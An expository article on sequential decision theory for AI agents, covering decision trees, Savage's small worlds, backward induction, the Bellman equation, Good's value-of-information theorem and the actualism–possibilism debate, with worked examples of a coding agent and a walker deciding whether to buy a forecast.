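# Sequential decisions and backward induction for AI agents that are uncertain about their own later choices

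## Decisions in sequence and the problem of one's own later choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and preferences. Sequential decision theory covers choices made in several steps, where the agent acts, learns something and acts again. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out most of the theory with people in mind, but it assumes little about an agent beyond beliefs, preferences and options, so it also applies to programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The main difficulty is that the value of a first step usually depends on later steps, which the agent has yet to choose.

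A coding agent asked to speed up a slow program can leave it alone or start rewriting the part that stores the data. Halfway through the rewrite, it will run tests and only then choose between finishing and rolling everything back. Finishing gives a fast program if the tests pass and a broken one if they fail. Rolling back restores the old program but wastes a night's computing.

### The tree and the numbers on it

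A decision tree lays this out from left to right in the order in which things happen.

```
□ tonight
├── leave the program alone ................. 70
└── start the rewrite
    └── ○ tests
        ├── pass (0.5) ── □ ─┬─ finish ...... 100
        │                    └─ roll back .... 60
        └── fail (0.5) ── □ ─┬─ finish ........ 0
                             └─ roll back .... 60
```

The squares are choice nodes, where the agent decides. The circle is a chance node, where something other than the agent's decision determines what happens, and each branch from it has a probability. The numbers at the ends are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the agent. A plan lists what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy, and game theorists call it a strategy.

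To compare plans, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the plan's expected utility:

- Start, then finish after a pass and roll back after a fail: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80
- Leave the program alone: 1 × 70 = 70

On these numbers the agent should start, as long as it will in fact roll back after a fail.

The utilities come from preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain, then Bangkok is worth 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4), so only the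 relative distances between utilities matter. The 60 for a rollback therefore means that the agent finds getting the old program back exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the fast program and a 40% chance of the broken one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions, each of which has critics.

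### A life as one decision

That theorem assumes that the probabilities in each gamble are given, which they rarely are in real decisions. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of a 1954 book, does not make this assumption. He describes decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each act has one result if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. Savage then derives probabilities from preferences, since someone who would rather stake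 a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads is more likely.

The table of acts leaves out later decisions, such as what to have for breakfast if the omelet is spoilt. Savage replies that the list of acts was too short, and that seemingly separate decisions over time can be treated as a single choice among plans. Instead of "break into bowl", the list should have included, for example, "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and "break into bowl, and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant".

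The coding agent's tree turns into a table by the same move.

| Plan | Tests would pass | Tests would fail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Start; finish whatever happens | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Start; finish after a pass, roll back after a fail | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Start; roll back after a pass, finish after a fail | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Start; roll back whatever happens | 60 | 60 | 60 |

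The four plans that begin with "start" correspond exactly to a construction in Savage. He takes a person who will choose between two options after observing whether an event has occurred, and rewrites her situation as a single choice among four acts.

He attaches a proverb to each attitude: "Look before you leap" for choosing a whole plan before acting, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for leaving later choices until they arise. He favours the first, and points to statisticians, who think it short-sighted to gather data before deciding how to analyse them.

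Looking before leaping, taken to its extreme, turns a whole life into one decision. The person would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every detail and against every state of the world, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability, even for planning a picnic or playing a game of chess, and not because she might later regret her choice. The number of policies grows quickly even in small problems. The coding agent had four policies because there were two possible test results and two options after each. With twenty possible test reports and two options after each, it would have 2²⁰ policies, which is over a million, even with only one later choice on any path.

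### Small worlds

Savage keeps the "look before you leap" principle anyway. He argues that people who cross a bridge when they come to it are still looking before they leap, but in a world they have made artificially small. The grand world includes everything the person cares about, and a small world ignores some of its distinctions. Suppose one egg in a dozen is brown, and a cook cares only about that one. She needs only two states, rotten and good, each of which combines 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the full dozen.

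A consequence in the small world is likewise an act in the grand world, with its own results still uncertain. Suppose Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. These look like three certain outcomes, but the convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and if someone in the family falls ill he will wish he had the money. In the coding agent's tree, the utility of 60 for a rollback also has to cover everything that may happen to the old program afterwards, including further choices by the agent itself. Cutting a tree short therefore puts a guess about the later choices into the utilities.

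Savage's condition for safely cutting a decision problem down to a small world is that the average difference in worth between two small-world consequences must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. The condition fails if, for example, an umbrella is worth 3 to a woman in the rain and 1 in the dry. If she gives rain a probability of 0.4 and can win an umbrella by betting on the weather, she will bet on rain, since 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 while 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Anyone who treats the umbrella as a fixed prize and infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she gives rain a probability of 1.2/1.8, or two thirds. Bets on lottery numbers avoid this problem, because for most people the worth of a car doesn't depend on which ticket is drawn. Savage thought it unlikely that a bad small world would mislead anyone, but he found no practical test for a good one and called this "ground for caution".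 He left the choice of a small world to judgment and experience.

Ken Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) complains that later users of the theory have forgotten Savage's caution. The axioms require only that a person's judgments be consistent with one another, and people do not start out consistent. Binmore thinks they become consistent by imagining each piece of information they might receive, asking what they would then believe, and adjusting their gut feelings until everything fits. They can do this only if they can list the information in advance. In a large world, a person will learn something whose implications she never explored, and she would be foolish not to think again, even if her earlier opinions do not support her new ones. Binmore attributes this argument to the passage where Savage ridicules the lifelong plan. That passage does not really support his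 reading, because it is about the size of the task, but the argument does not depend on it.

Whether a world counts as small also seems to depend on the agent. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to think decisions through in advance, and a large world as one where some decisions can't be thought through until they arise. By that test chess is large for a human player, although Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses the terms differently in *Instrumental Divergence*, and admits to bending them slightly. He calls a decision "grand world" when each possible outcome is described fully enough to show which option the agent took.

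### A choice that is one's own and out of reach

In the timeless scheme the person decides only once, but the coding agent may have to decide again later. Tonight it can only start the rewrite or leave the program alone. The table also includes the plan "Start, and roll back if the tests fail", but nothing the agent does tonight carries out the rollback. If the tests fail, it will have to choose then whether to roll back.

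The table's rows list what the agent controls and its columns list states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as features of the world that the agent has no control over. The later choice could go in either, because it is the agent's own but tonight the agent can only predict it. If the rollback goes in a row, the agent can choose a plan that includes it, the best plan is worth 80, and the agent starts. But suppose that this agent always presses on once it has spent half a night on a job. If that fact goes in a column, with probability 1, starting is worth 50, which is less than the 70 for leaving the program alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws up both tables for Ulysses, the sailor in Homer's *Odyssey* who would like to hear the sirens sing and still get home. In one table, "sail unconstrained, then home" is among his options. In the other, his surrender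 to the song is a state with probability 1, and his best option is to have his crew tie him to the mast.

An agent may be unsure of its later choices for different reasons, the mildest of which is missing evidence. The coding agent doesn't know how the tests will come out, but if that is all it doesn't know, it can plan a choice for every result. Its plan won't cover evidence of a kind it never listed, such as a test report showing that the old program has been corrupting data for months. Decision theorists call this unawareness. The agent can prepare for it only if it suspects that its list is incomplete. It can then set aside some probability for the unforeseen, though it has to guess how likely the unforeseen is and how bad.

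Preferences can change simply because time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experimental research suggesting that people and other animals discount future rewards in a way that can make them come to prefer a small early reward over a larger late one as the early one approaches. Someone who plans to save for retirement, for example, prefers one last indulgence each time the day to start arrives. Her plan fails even if she foresaw all the evidence, because when she has to carry out the plan, she ranks the same outcomes differently than she did when she made it.

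An agent may also be uncertain about its later choices because it can make plain mistakes, such as misreading a log or getting a sum wrong. Savage meant his theory mainly as a standard for policing his own decisions, and he expected people to fall short of it just as they fall short of logic. He remarks that anyone who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Like that digit, a later choice may be unknown only because the agent hasn't yet done the thinking that will settle it. A chess player, for example, may not be able to say how she will answer a move until she has the position in front of her. Although chance plays no part in her choice, she may be able to give only a probability for it beforehand.

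The agent that reaches a later node may also differ from the one that drew the tree. A developer may retrain the agent in the meantime or replace the model it runs on, or the agent may alter itself. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent that could enhance its own cognition, and observes that doing so seems to leave more to chance, insofar as the agent won't know what it will choose afterwards. Such changes are especially hard to represent in a tree because they can alter both the agent's preferences and the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

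Decision theorists have three main approaches to choosing the first step under such conditions. In naive choice, the agent starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether its later self, with the beliefs and preferences it will have at the later node, will follow that plan. In sophisticated choice, the agent predicts what its later self will do and picks the best first step given that prediction, working backwards from the end of the tree. The Bellman equation is the general form of this procedure. In resolute choice, the agent picks the best plan at the outset and keeps to it, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh at the later node.

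The three approaches give different results for the coding agent that tends to press on. If it is naive, it starts, expecting an average of 80, but averages 50. If it is sophisticated, it leaves the program alone and gets 70. If it is resolute, it starts, rolls back when the tests fail and averages 80, provided it can hold to a plan that its later self would rather drop.

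## Solving a decision tree from the end backwards

To choose its first step, a sophisticated agent begins with the choices it would make last, because only their results don't depend on further choices. Suppose for now that its later self will have the same preferences and will pick the best option at every node. Backward induction then goes as follows:

1. Find the choice nodes with no further choices after them. Work out the expected utility of each option there, using the probabilities the agent would have on arrival.
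2. Mark the best option at each of these nodes and write its expected utility on the node. That number is the node's continuation value, which is what it is worth to arrive there.
3. Move one node towards the start. On a chance node, multiply each value that follows by its probability and write down the sum. On a choice node, mark the best option and write down its value.
4. Repeat until the first node has a value. The marked options form the plan.

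In the coding agent's tree, finishing (100) is better than rolling back (60) if the tests pass, and rolling back (60) is better than finishing (0) if they fail. The chance node for the tests therefore has a value of 80, the same as the best plan in the earlier table, and starting is better than leaving the program alone. The agent never has to evaluate the plan "start; finish whatever happens", because it has already ruled out finishing after a fail.

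### A walk in the Lake District

An example in which information can be bought shows more of the method. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, describe someone who is walking in the Lake District tomorrow and must decide whether to take a waterproof. The walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather with the waterproof, and 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather without it. Before deciding, the walker can pay 1 for a newspaper with a weather forecast.

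```
□ newspaper?
├── don't buy ── □ ─┬─ take waterproof .... ○ rain 10, dry 15
│                   └─ leave it ........... ○ rain  5, dry 20
└── buy ── ○ forecast
           ├── rain ── □ ─┬─ take waterproof .... ○ rain 9, dry 14
           │              └─ leave it ........... ○ rain 4, dry 19
           └── dry ─── □ ─┬─ take waterproof .... ○ rain 9, dry 14
                          └─ leave it ........... ○ rain 4, dry 19
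```

Huntley and Troffaes give no probabilities because their results don't need any. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% and the forecast is right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains.

Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14. The walker would leave it at home, so the node after "don't buy" gets 14.

With the newspaper, she first needs the probability of rain after each forecast. Out of 100 such days, 40 are rainy, and the newspaper predicts rain on 36 of them. The other 60 are dry, and it wrongly predicts rain on 6. A forecast of rain therefore comes on 42 days, 36 of them rainy, which makes the probability of rain 36/42, or about 86%. A dry forecast comes on the remaining 58 days, of which 4 are rainy, or about 7%. The values after each forecast, with the price of the newspaper already taken off, are:

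| Forecast | Probability of the forecast | Take the waterproof | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.42 | 9.71 | 6.14 |
| Dry | 0.58 | 13.66 | 17.97 |

She would take the waterproof if the forecast was for rain and leave it behind if the forecast was for dry weather. Buying the forecast therefore has an expected value of 0.42 × 9.71 + 0.58 × 17.97 = 14.5, compared with 14 for not buying it, so she should buy it.

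The newspaper changes what she does on 42 days out of 100. On 36 of them it rains, and the waterproof makes the walk better by 5 points. On the other 6 it stays dry, and the waterproof makes the walk worse by 5. The net gain is (36 − 6) × 5 = 150 points over 100 days, or 1.5 a day. Subtracting the newspaper's price of 1 point leaves a gain of half a point. She should not buy the newspaper if it costs more than 1.5 points.

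She could also have listed every plan and compared them all at once. Decision theorists call such a list the normal form of the problem, and the tree its extensive form. There are six plans:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Don't buy; take the waterproof | 13 |
| Don't buy; leave it | 14 |
| Buy; take it whatever the forecast | 12 |
| Buy; leave it whatever the forecast | 13 |
| Buy; take it if the forecast is rain, leave it if dry | 14.5 |
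| Buy; leave it if the forecast is rain, take it if dry | 10.5 |

The best plan and its value are the same as before.

### The Bellman equation

Richard Bellman, who popularised this method in the 1950s and 1960s, based it on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever an agent's first step, the rest of a best plan must itself be a best plan from the situation that step leads to. Wu (2023) introduces the principle in lecture slides that begin with finding the shortest route through a network. The best route from a junction to the destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction.

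For a problem with a fixed number of steps, the Bellman equation puts this into symbols:

```
Vₜ(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

s′

V_T(s) = u(s)
```

- t is the number of steps taken so far, and T is the number at which the problem ends.
- s is the situation the agent is in, including whatever it has learned that bears on the future. Engineers call this the state, which is a narrower notion than Savage's state of the world.
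- A(s) is the set of options open to the agent in s, and a is one of them.
- r(s, a) is what the agent gains at once by choosing a in s. A cost is a negative gain.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent lands in situation s′ if it chooses a in s. The sign Σ means that the agent adds up the products for every possible s′.
- Vₜ(s) is the continuation value of being in s after t steps.
- u(s) is the utility of ending in s.

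The second line gives the values at the end. The first line then gives the values one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on back to the start.

For the walker, T is 2, because she chooses about the newspaper and then about the waterproof. If the newspaper's price counts as an immediate cost and not as part of the final payoffs, arriving at the second choice is worth 10.71 after a forecast of rain, 18.97 after a dry one and 14 with no forecast. The equation for the first choice then reads:

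```
V₀ = max( 0 + 14,  −1 + 0.42 × 10.71 + 0.58 × 18.97 ) = max( 14, 14.5 ) = 14.5
```

Working backwards through the tree needs only the utilities at the end, but the equation also covers problems in which gains and costs come at every step and the agent cares about their sum. *Dynamic Programming* (Shimkin, 2011) lists such additive costs among the features of the standard model, along with finite numbers of situations and options. Problems with no last step need a different method because there is no final choice to start from.

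Shimkin says the purpose of working backwards is to reduce computation. It doesn't save the walker any, because her tree has eleven nodes to evaluate and only six plans. The savings appear in larger trees, such as one with five choices in a row, where every choice is between two options and every option leads to one of two chance results. That tree has 341 choice nodes and 682 chance nodes, so backward induction needs 1,023 values, but there are 2³¹ plans, which is over two billion. Plans multiply so fast because each one combines a choice for every node it might reach, whereas backward induction evaluates each node only once.

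Backward induction reduces the computation even more when different paths lead to the same situation, as routes through a town cross at the same junctions. The agent can then store one value for each situation at each step and reuse it, which is called dynamic programming. With 1,000 possible situations, 10 options in each and 50 steps, it has to evaluate 50 × 1,000 × 10 = 500,000 options. There are 10 to the power of 50,000 possible plans, even counting only those in which each choice depends on just the current situation and step.

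The number of situations can also grow too large to handle. If a coding agent's situation includes which of thirty files it has changed, that alone makes over a billion situations. Bellman's method needs a value for each of them, so the agent again has to choose a small world, either by simplifying its description of the situation or by looking ahead only to some point and guessing the value there.

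### Why the two methods agree

The agreement between the list of plans and the tree depends on assumptions about the walker. They are easiest to see if the value of each choice after a forecast is multiplied out by the probability of that forecast. Leaving aside the price of the newspaper, the products are:

| Forecast | Take the waterproof | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4.5 | 3 |
| Dry | 8.5 | 11 |

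The expected utility of a plan that begins with buying the newspaper is the sum of one number from each row, minus 1 for the purchase. You can find the best such plan by comparing all four sums, or by working backwards and adding only the larger number from each row. Both methods give 4.5 + 11 − 1 = 14.5, because the choice in one row doesn't change the numbers in the other.

That last step holds because the walker maximises expected utility. The dry row's contribution depends on what she gets on days with a dry forecast and how likely those days are, not on what she would have got after a forecast of rain. This is a form of separability, and it fails for agents with certain attitudes to risk, because the value they put on one row could depend on what is in the other.

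She must also update by conditioning. After she reads the forecast, her new probability of rain is her earlier probability of rain together with that forecast, divided by her earlier probability of the forecast. In the list of plans, a rainy day with a rain forecast has probability 0.36. At the later node, where she has read a forecast of rain, her probability of rain is 0.36/0.42. Multiplying this by the 0.42 chance of reaching that node gives 0.36 again, so both methods give the rainy day the same weight. If she read a forecast of rain and still put the chance of rain at 40%, she would leave the waterproof at home, even though she takes it under the best plan on the list.

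Her preferences must also stay the same, so a dry walk without the waterproof must be worth 20 to her both tonight and tomorrow morning. And she must expect to pick the best option when the time comes, because buying the forecast could be worth less than 14.5 if she might misuse it.

Huntley and Troffaes also assume act-state independence, which here means that the newspaper and the waterproof neither affect the weather nor are signs of it. They note that agreement between backward induction and the list of plans also requires every branch of a chance node to have a probability above zero. If the tree included a forecast of snow that the walker was certain the newspaper would never print, a plan with a foolish response to snow would have the same expected utility as the same plan with a sensible response. The two plans would rank equally in the list, but backward induction would still reject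 the foolish response at its node.

None of this shows that an agent ought to be like the walker. Peter Hammond argued that it should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that only such an agent can plan to follow every path it judges best at the start.

### Free evidence never hurts on average

The newspaper also illustrates a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent can look at free evidence before choosing, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing immediately, and a higher one if the evidence might change the choice for the better.

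Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched an earlier form of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that Savage had proved one in 1954.

The proof is short. Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the acts, e₁, e₂ and so on for the possible pieces of evidence, and EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) for the expected utility of act Aⱼ once the agent has learned eₖ. The two options are then worth:

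```
choosing now:           max over j of  Σₖ P(eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)
looking, then choosing: Σₖ P(eₖ) · max over j of EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)
```

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes the first line as the maximum of an average and the second as the average of the maxima. After each piece of evidence, any given act does at most as well as the act that is best after that evidence, so its average over all the evidence is at most the second line. This holds for the act that looks best now, whose average is the first line, so the first line can't exceed the second.

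The walker's best single act is to leave the waterproof at home, which gives 3 + 11 = 14. With a free forecast, she could pick the better act in each row and get 4.5 + 11 = 15.5. If the forecast were right only 55% of the time, a prediction of rain would raise the probability of rain from 40% to about 45%. Taking the waterproof is worthwhile only when that probability is above 50%, so she would leave it at home whatever the forecast, and the forecast would be worth nothing.

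Ramsey and Skyrms both show the same thing with a graph. For the walker, the graph plots the expected utility of her best act against the probability of rain. It falls steeply from 20 while leaving the waterproof is best, then less steeply once taking it is best, so it bends upwards at 50%. The forecast changes her probability of rain from 40% to either 86% or 7%, which average 40% when weighted by how likely each forecast is. A straight line between the points at 7% and 86% lies above the graph, and its height at 40% is 15.5, compared with 14 on the graph.

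Good's proof uses the assumptions that make the two methods agree, and Skyrms illustrates how each assumption can fail. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so his test changes the thing it was meant to measure. A prisoner expects a mindworm to make her believe the opposite of whatever she observes, so she doesn't expect to condition on the evidence. A compulsive loser draws the right conclusions from the evidence but then picks the worst act.

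*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists countably additive proper priors as a technical condition. This means that the agent's starting probabilities sum to one and add up in the usual way even over an infinite list of possibilities. The walker meets this condition automatically because there are only two forecasts and two kinds of weather.

Schwarz thinks the theorem is false as people usually state it. In one of his cases, someone is choosing between a crime novel, which she would enjoy for the suspense, and a biography. She can first read a summary of the novel's plot for free, but then she would know who the villain is and would prefer the biography, so she is better off not reading the summary. Most of his other cases depend on someone having predicted what the person choosing would do.

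A defender of Good can answer that Skyrms had already excluded the novel, since he points out that the proof treats the acts available after the evidence as equivalent to those available before it. Reading a novel with a known ending is not equivalent to reading it in suspense. But Schwarz explains why the problem is easy to miss. The villain's identity makes no difference to her enjoyment, so conditioning on "the butler did it" leaves the novel just as attractive. Learning the answer spoils the novel because she also learns that she knows it. In realistic cases, Schwarz adds, people always learn something of this kind along with the answer. Usually it doesn't matter, as the walker's enjoyment of a dry day hardly depends on having known that it would be dry. Before applying the theorem, an agent should ask whether it cares about being informed as well as about the facts.

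The evidence doesn't have to be certain. The walker might glimpse a headline in poor light and become fairly sure that it predicts rain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to such cases, using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Skyrms drops nearly every restriction on how the agent's beliefs may change, so that simply thinking a problem over can count as evidence. His one remaining condition is that if the agent supposes it will end up giving some claim a probability of 0.8, then on that supposition it must already give the claim a probability of 0.8. In other words, the agent must regard the coming change as learning, which the prisoner with the mindworm does not.

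Under this condition, Good's theorem becomes a result about later selves. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a general proof and rephrases the theorem for AI alignment as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". On this reading, an agent loses nothing on average by leaving a choice to its later self if that self has the same preferences, has learned more and can still do everything the present self could. The paper connects this with the hope that agents could trust smarter versions of themselves. That is a bigger step, because a later self that reasons differently, rather than just having more information, satisfies Skyrms's condition only if the present self has grounds to trust the new reasoning.

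### Working backwards without a single ranking

Backward induction, as described so far, assigns one number to each node. Some agents can't assign these numbers because they can't give precise probabilities or can't rank all their options. Huntley and Troffaes ask when such an agent can still work backwards. They assume only that the agent can pick out the options it finds acceptable from any set, given what it knows. It may accept several without regarding them as equally good.

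In their version of the procedure, the agent keeps all the acceptable plans at each node, passes them back to the previous node, and applies its rule again to all the plans that reach that node. The procedure works if it always yields the same plans as applying the rule once to the full list of plans. This requires that no plan the agent rejects at a late node is part of an acceptable plan for the whole tree.

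One property that guarantees this is subtree perfectness, which they adapt from the economist Reinhard Selten's work on games. An agent has it if its verdict at a node is the same whether it considers the rest of the tree or only what can still happen from there. They prove that an agent comparing whole plans has this property exactly when its rule meets three conditions:

- If two options give the same results in every case that is still possible, the agent accepts both or neither.
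- The agent's verdicts come from a complete ranking of the options, with ties allowed and no cycles.
- If several options differ only in what happens when it rains, the agent accepts the same ones before and after learning that it will rain.

An expected-utility maximiser meets all three. Subtree perfectness is therefore sufficient for backward induction to work, but Huntley and Troffaes show that it is not necessary.

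Their counterexample uses an agent that rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose that the walker has no idea how likely rain is and there is no newspaper. On the way out she can borrow a friend's good coat, which makes the walk worth 11 in rain and 16 in dry weather. Or she can go on to the hall and choose there between taking her own waterproof (10 in rain, 15 in dry weather) and going without (5 and 20).

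Looking only at the hall, she accepts both options, because the waterproof is better in rain and going without is better in dry weather. Looking at the whole tree, she rejects the waterproof, because the friend's coat is better in any weather. She accepts both borrowing the coat and going on to the hall and taking nothing. Her verdict on the waterproof depends on what else is in the tree, so she lacks subtree perfectness. Backward induction still works, because she keeps both options at the hall, carries them back to the earlier choice, compares them with the coat and then drops the waterproof, as she would if she considered all the options at once.

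Backward induction requires less than a complete ranking of the options. Removing rejected options must not change which of the remaining ones the agent finds acceptable, and an option rejected from a short list must stay rejected when the list gets longer. An option acceptable in advance must remain acceptable once the agent learns that the event it was meant for has happened, but an option acceptable at that point need not have been acceptable in advance. The condition about options with identical results also still applies, in a slightly weaker form.

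An agent without a complete ranking can check its rule against these conditions and, if the rule passes, prune a large tree from the end without losing any acceptable plan. It has to carry back every surviving plan, so it may save less work than an expected-utility maximiser does. It also has to keep the result after taking the first step. If the walker goes on to the hall and decides afresh there, she may well take her waterproof and have a worse walk, whatever the weather, than she would have had in the friend's coat.

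Huntley and Troffaes accept that only the agent's own resolve keeps it following such a plan. They suggest that a complete plan may be an acceptable solution only when the agent cannot change its mind, for example because it has instructed others in advance to carry out the actions.

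## Estimating one's own later choices

The value of 14.5 for buying the newspaper holds only if the walker chooses correctly about the waterproof in the morning. She could misread the forecast, or be late and rush out without the waterproof, and the tree should allow for those mistakes.

### Settled, best or average

She can treat the later choice in the tree as settled. She predicts which option she will take, deletes the others, and gives the node that option's expected utility. The coding agent that always presses on used this method to get its value of 50 for starting the rewrite.

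She can also enter the choice as the best available option, as backward induction has done so far:

```
V(n) = max over a of EU(a | n)
```

Or she can treat her own later choice as a chance event, like the weather, and take a weighted average:

```
V(n) = Σ p(a | n) · EU(a | n)
```

Here n is the later node, a is an option there, and EU(a | n) is the expected utility of taking a at n. The new term, p(a | n), is the probability she now gives to choosing a if she reaches n. The other two methods are special cases of this average. Treating the later choice as settled gives the chosen option a probability of 1, and taking the maximum gives the best option a probability of 1. The average can never exceed the maximum.

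For the coding agent whose tests have failed, rolling back is worth 60 and finishing is worth 0. The three entries give:

| Entry for the choice after a fail | Value of that node | Value of starting |
|---|---|---|
| Settled: it will finish | 0 | 50 |
| Maximum | 60 | 80 |
| Average: it finishes with probability 1/4 | 45 | 72.5 |

If q is the probability that the agent continues after a fail, starting is worth 80 − 30q. Leaving the program alone is worth 70, so the agent should start only if q is below one third.

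An agent can treat a later choice as settled only if it knows what its later self would do. Schwarz calls this condition Future Determinacy in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a post about causal decision theory, which judges options by what they would bring about. He finds the condition implausible as a general assumption but thinks it often holds, because an agent that knows its later self to be rational can usually work out what that self would choose. The exception is a tie, where either of two options would be rational and the agent can't tell which it will pick. Ties usually don't affect the calculation, because if both options are worth 60, any mixture of them is normally worth 60 too. But Schwarz is writing about ideally rational agents with stable desires, unlike the walker in a hurry.

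### How often the walker can afford to be wrong

Suppose the walker acts against the forecast with probability e, whichever forecast she reads. Following the forecast gives 14.5 and doing the opposite gives 10.5, so buying the newspaper is worth

```
(1 − e) × 14.5 + e × 10.5 = 14.5 − 4e
```

Not buying the newspaper is worth 14, so buying it stops being worthwhile when e exceeds 1/8. A walker who makes a mistake one morning in seven should not buy it, even though the forecast is no less accurate and a more careful walker would benefit from it.

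The threshold holds only if she makes no mistakes without the newspaper. If she is just as likely to take the wrong option without it, the value of that branch falls to 14 − e, and the newspaper is worth buying until e reaches 1/6. The threshold also depends on which forecast she tends to ignore, because always ignoring a dry forecast would lose her 2.5 points on average and always ignoring a rain forecast only 1.5. If she always followed a rain forecast, she could ignore one dry forecast in five before the newspaper stopped being worth buying.

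Even free evidence can hurt her. With a free forecast, she would get 15.5 − 4e, which is less than 14 when e is above 3/8. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies to agents who will use the evidence well.

An extra option can lower a node's value when that value is an average over the agent's likely choices, but not when it is the maximum, since the agent is then assumed to ignore worse options. If the coding agent could not finish after a fail, starting would be worth 80 whatever its habits. Being able to finish lowers that value to 80 − 30q. The extra option need not be disastrous to have this effect. Suppose the walker's hall also holds a heavy old coat, that the walk is worth 12 in it, and that after a dry forecast she would grab it one time in five and otherwise choose correctly. The value of that node then drops from 17.97 to 16.78. An agent that expects to make mistakes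 can therefore have good reason to remove such options beforehand.

Estimating e from past conduct can count good choices as mistakes. Suppose the walker ignores the forecast on one morning in ten, but only when she can see from the window that it is wrong. Counting those mornings as mistakes would deduct 0.4 points for choices that make her walks better. The formula must therefore use the expected utility of an option given that she chooses it at that node, including whatever her choice indicates about the world.

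### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long argued over whether to use the maximum or the prediction. Their standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper that will soon serve as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a mediocre reviewer and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student gets no offer. The professor can write the review, but if she agreed to, she would freely put it off until it was too late.

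Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her over time. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because the outcome would in fact be better if she declined than if she agreed. If agreeing and following through is worth 100, declining is worth 60, and agreeing without following through is worth 0, then possibilists compare 100 with 60 because she could follow through, while actualists compare 0 with 60 because she would not.

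Both sides can agree that she is able to write the review in one sense, because each step will be open to her when she gets to it, but not in another, because wanting or resolving today to write it wouldn't get it written. They disagree about which kind of ability makes something an option that morality should assess.

The objection to possibilism that seems hardest to answer involves higher stakes. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a doctor, Stella, who can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him, and if he gets neither, he stays ill. In one version of the case, the first injection alone kills him, and Stella would freely fail to give the second. According to possibilism, she ought to give the first, but if she does, the patient dies.

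Possibilists answer by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Stella ought, unconditionally, to give both injections, but given that she won't give the second, she ought to give neither. This makes their view much less shocking. But if Stella knows she won't give the second injection, she will act on the conditional obligation, so her choice will depend on the prediction that possibilism had excluded from consideration.

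The complaint against actualism is that it excuses people for their own bad character. The professor escapes the duty to help merely because she is disposed to shirk it. In the encyclopedia's harsher example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he should kill one today.

Actualists can reply that the ten deaths would be just as real even if the murderer could have avoided them. Securitist views give a more convincing answer, which is that an agent may treat a later choice as fixed only if nothing it could intend now would change it. If the murderer could resolve this morning to kill nobody, and would then keep to it, he can't cite tomorrow's murders as a reason for today's. But if no resolution he could make would stop him, securitism lets him cite them, and the actualist verdict remains hard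 to accept.

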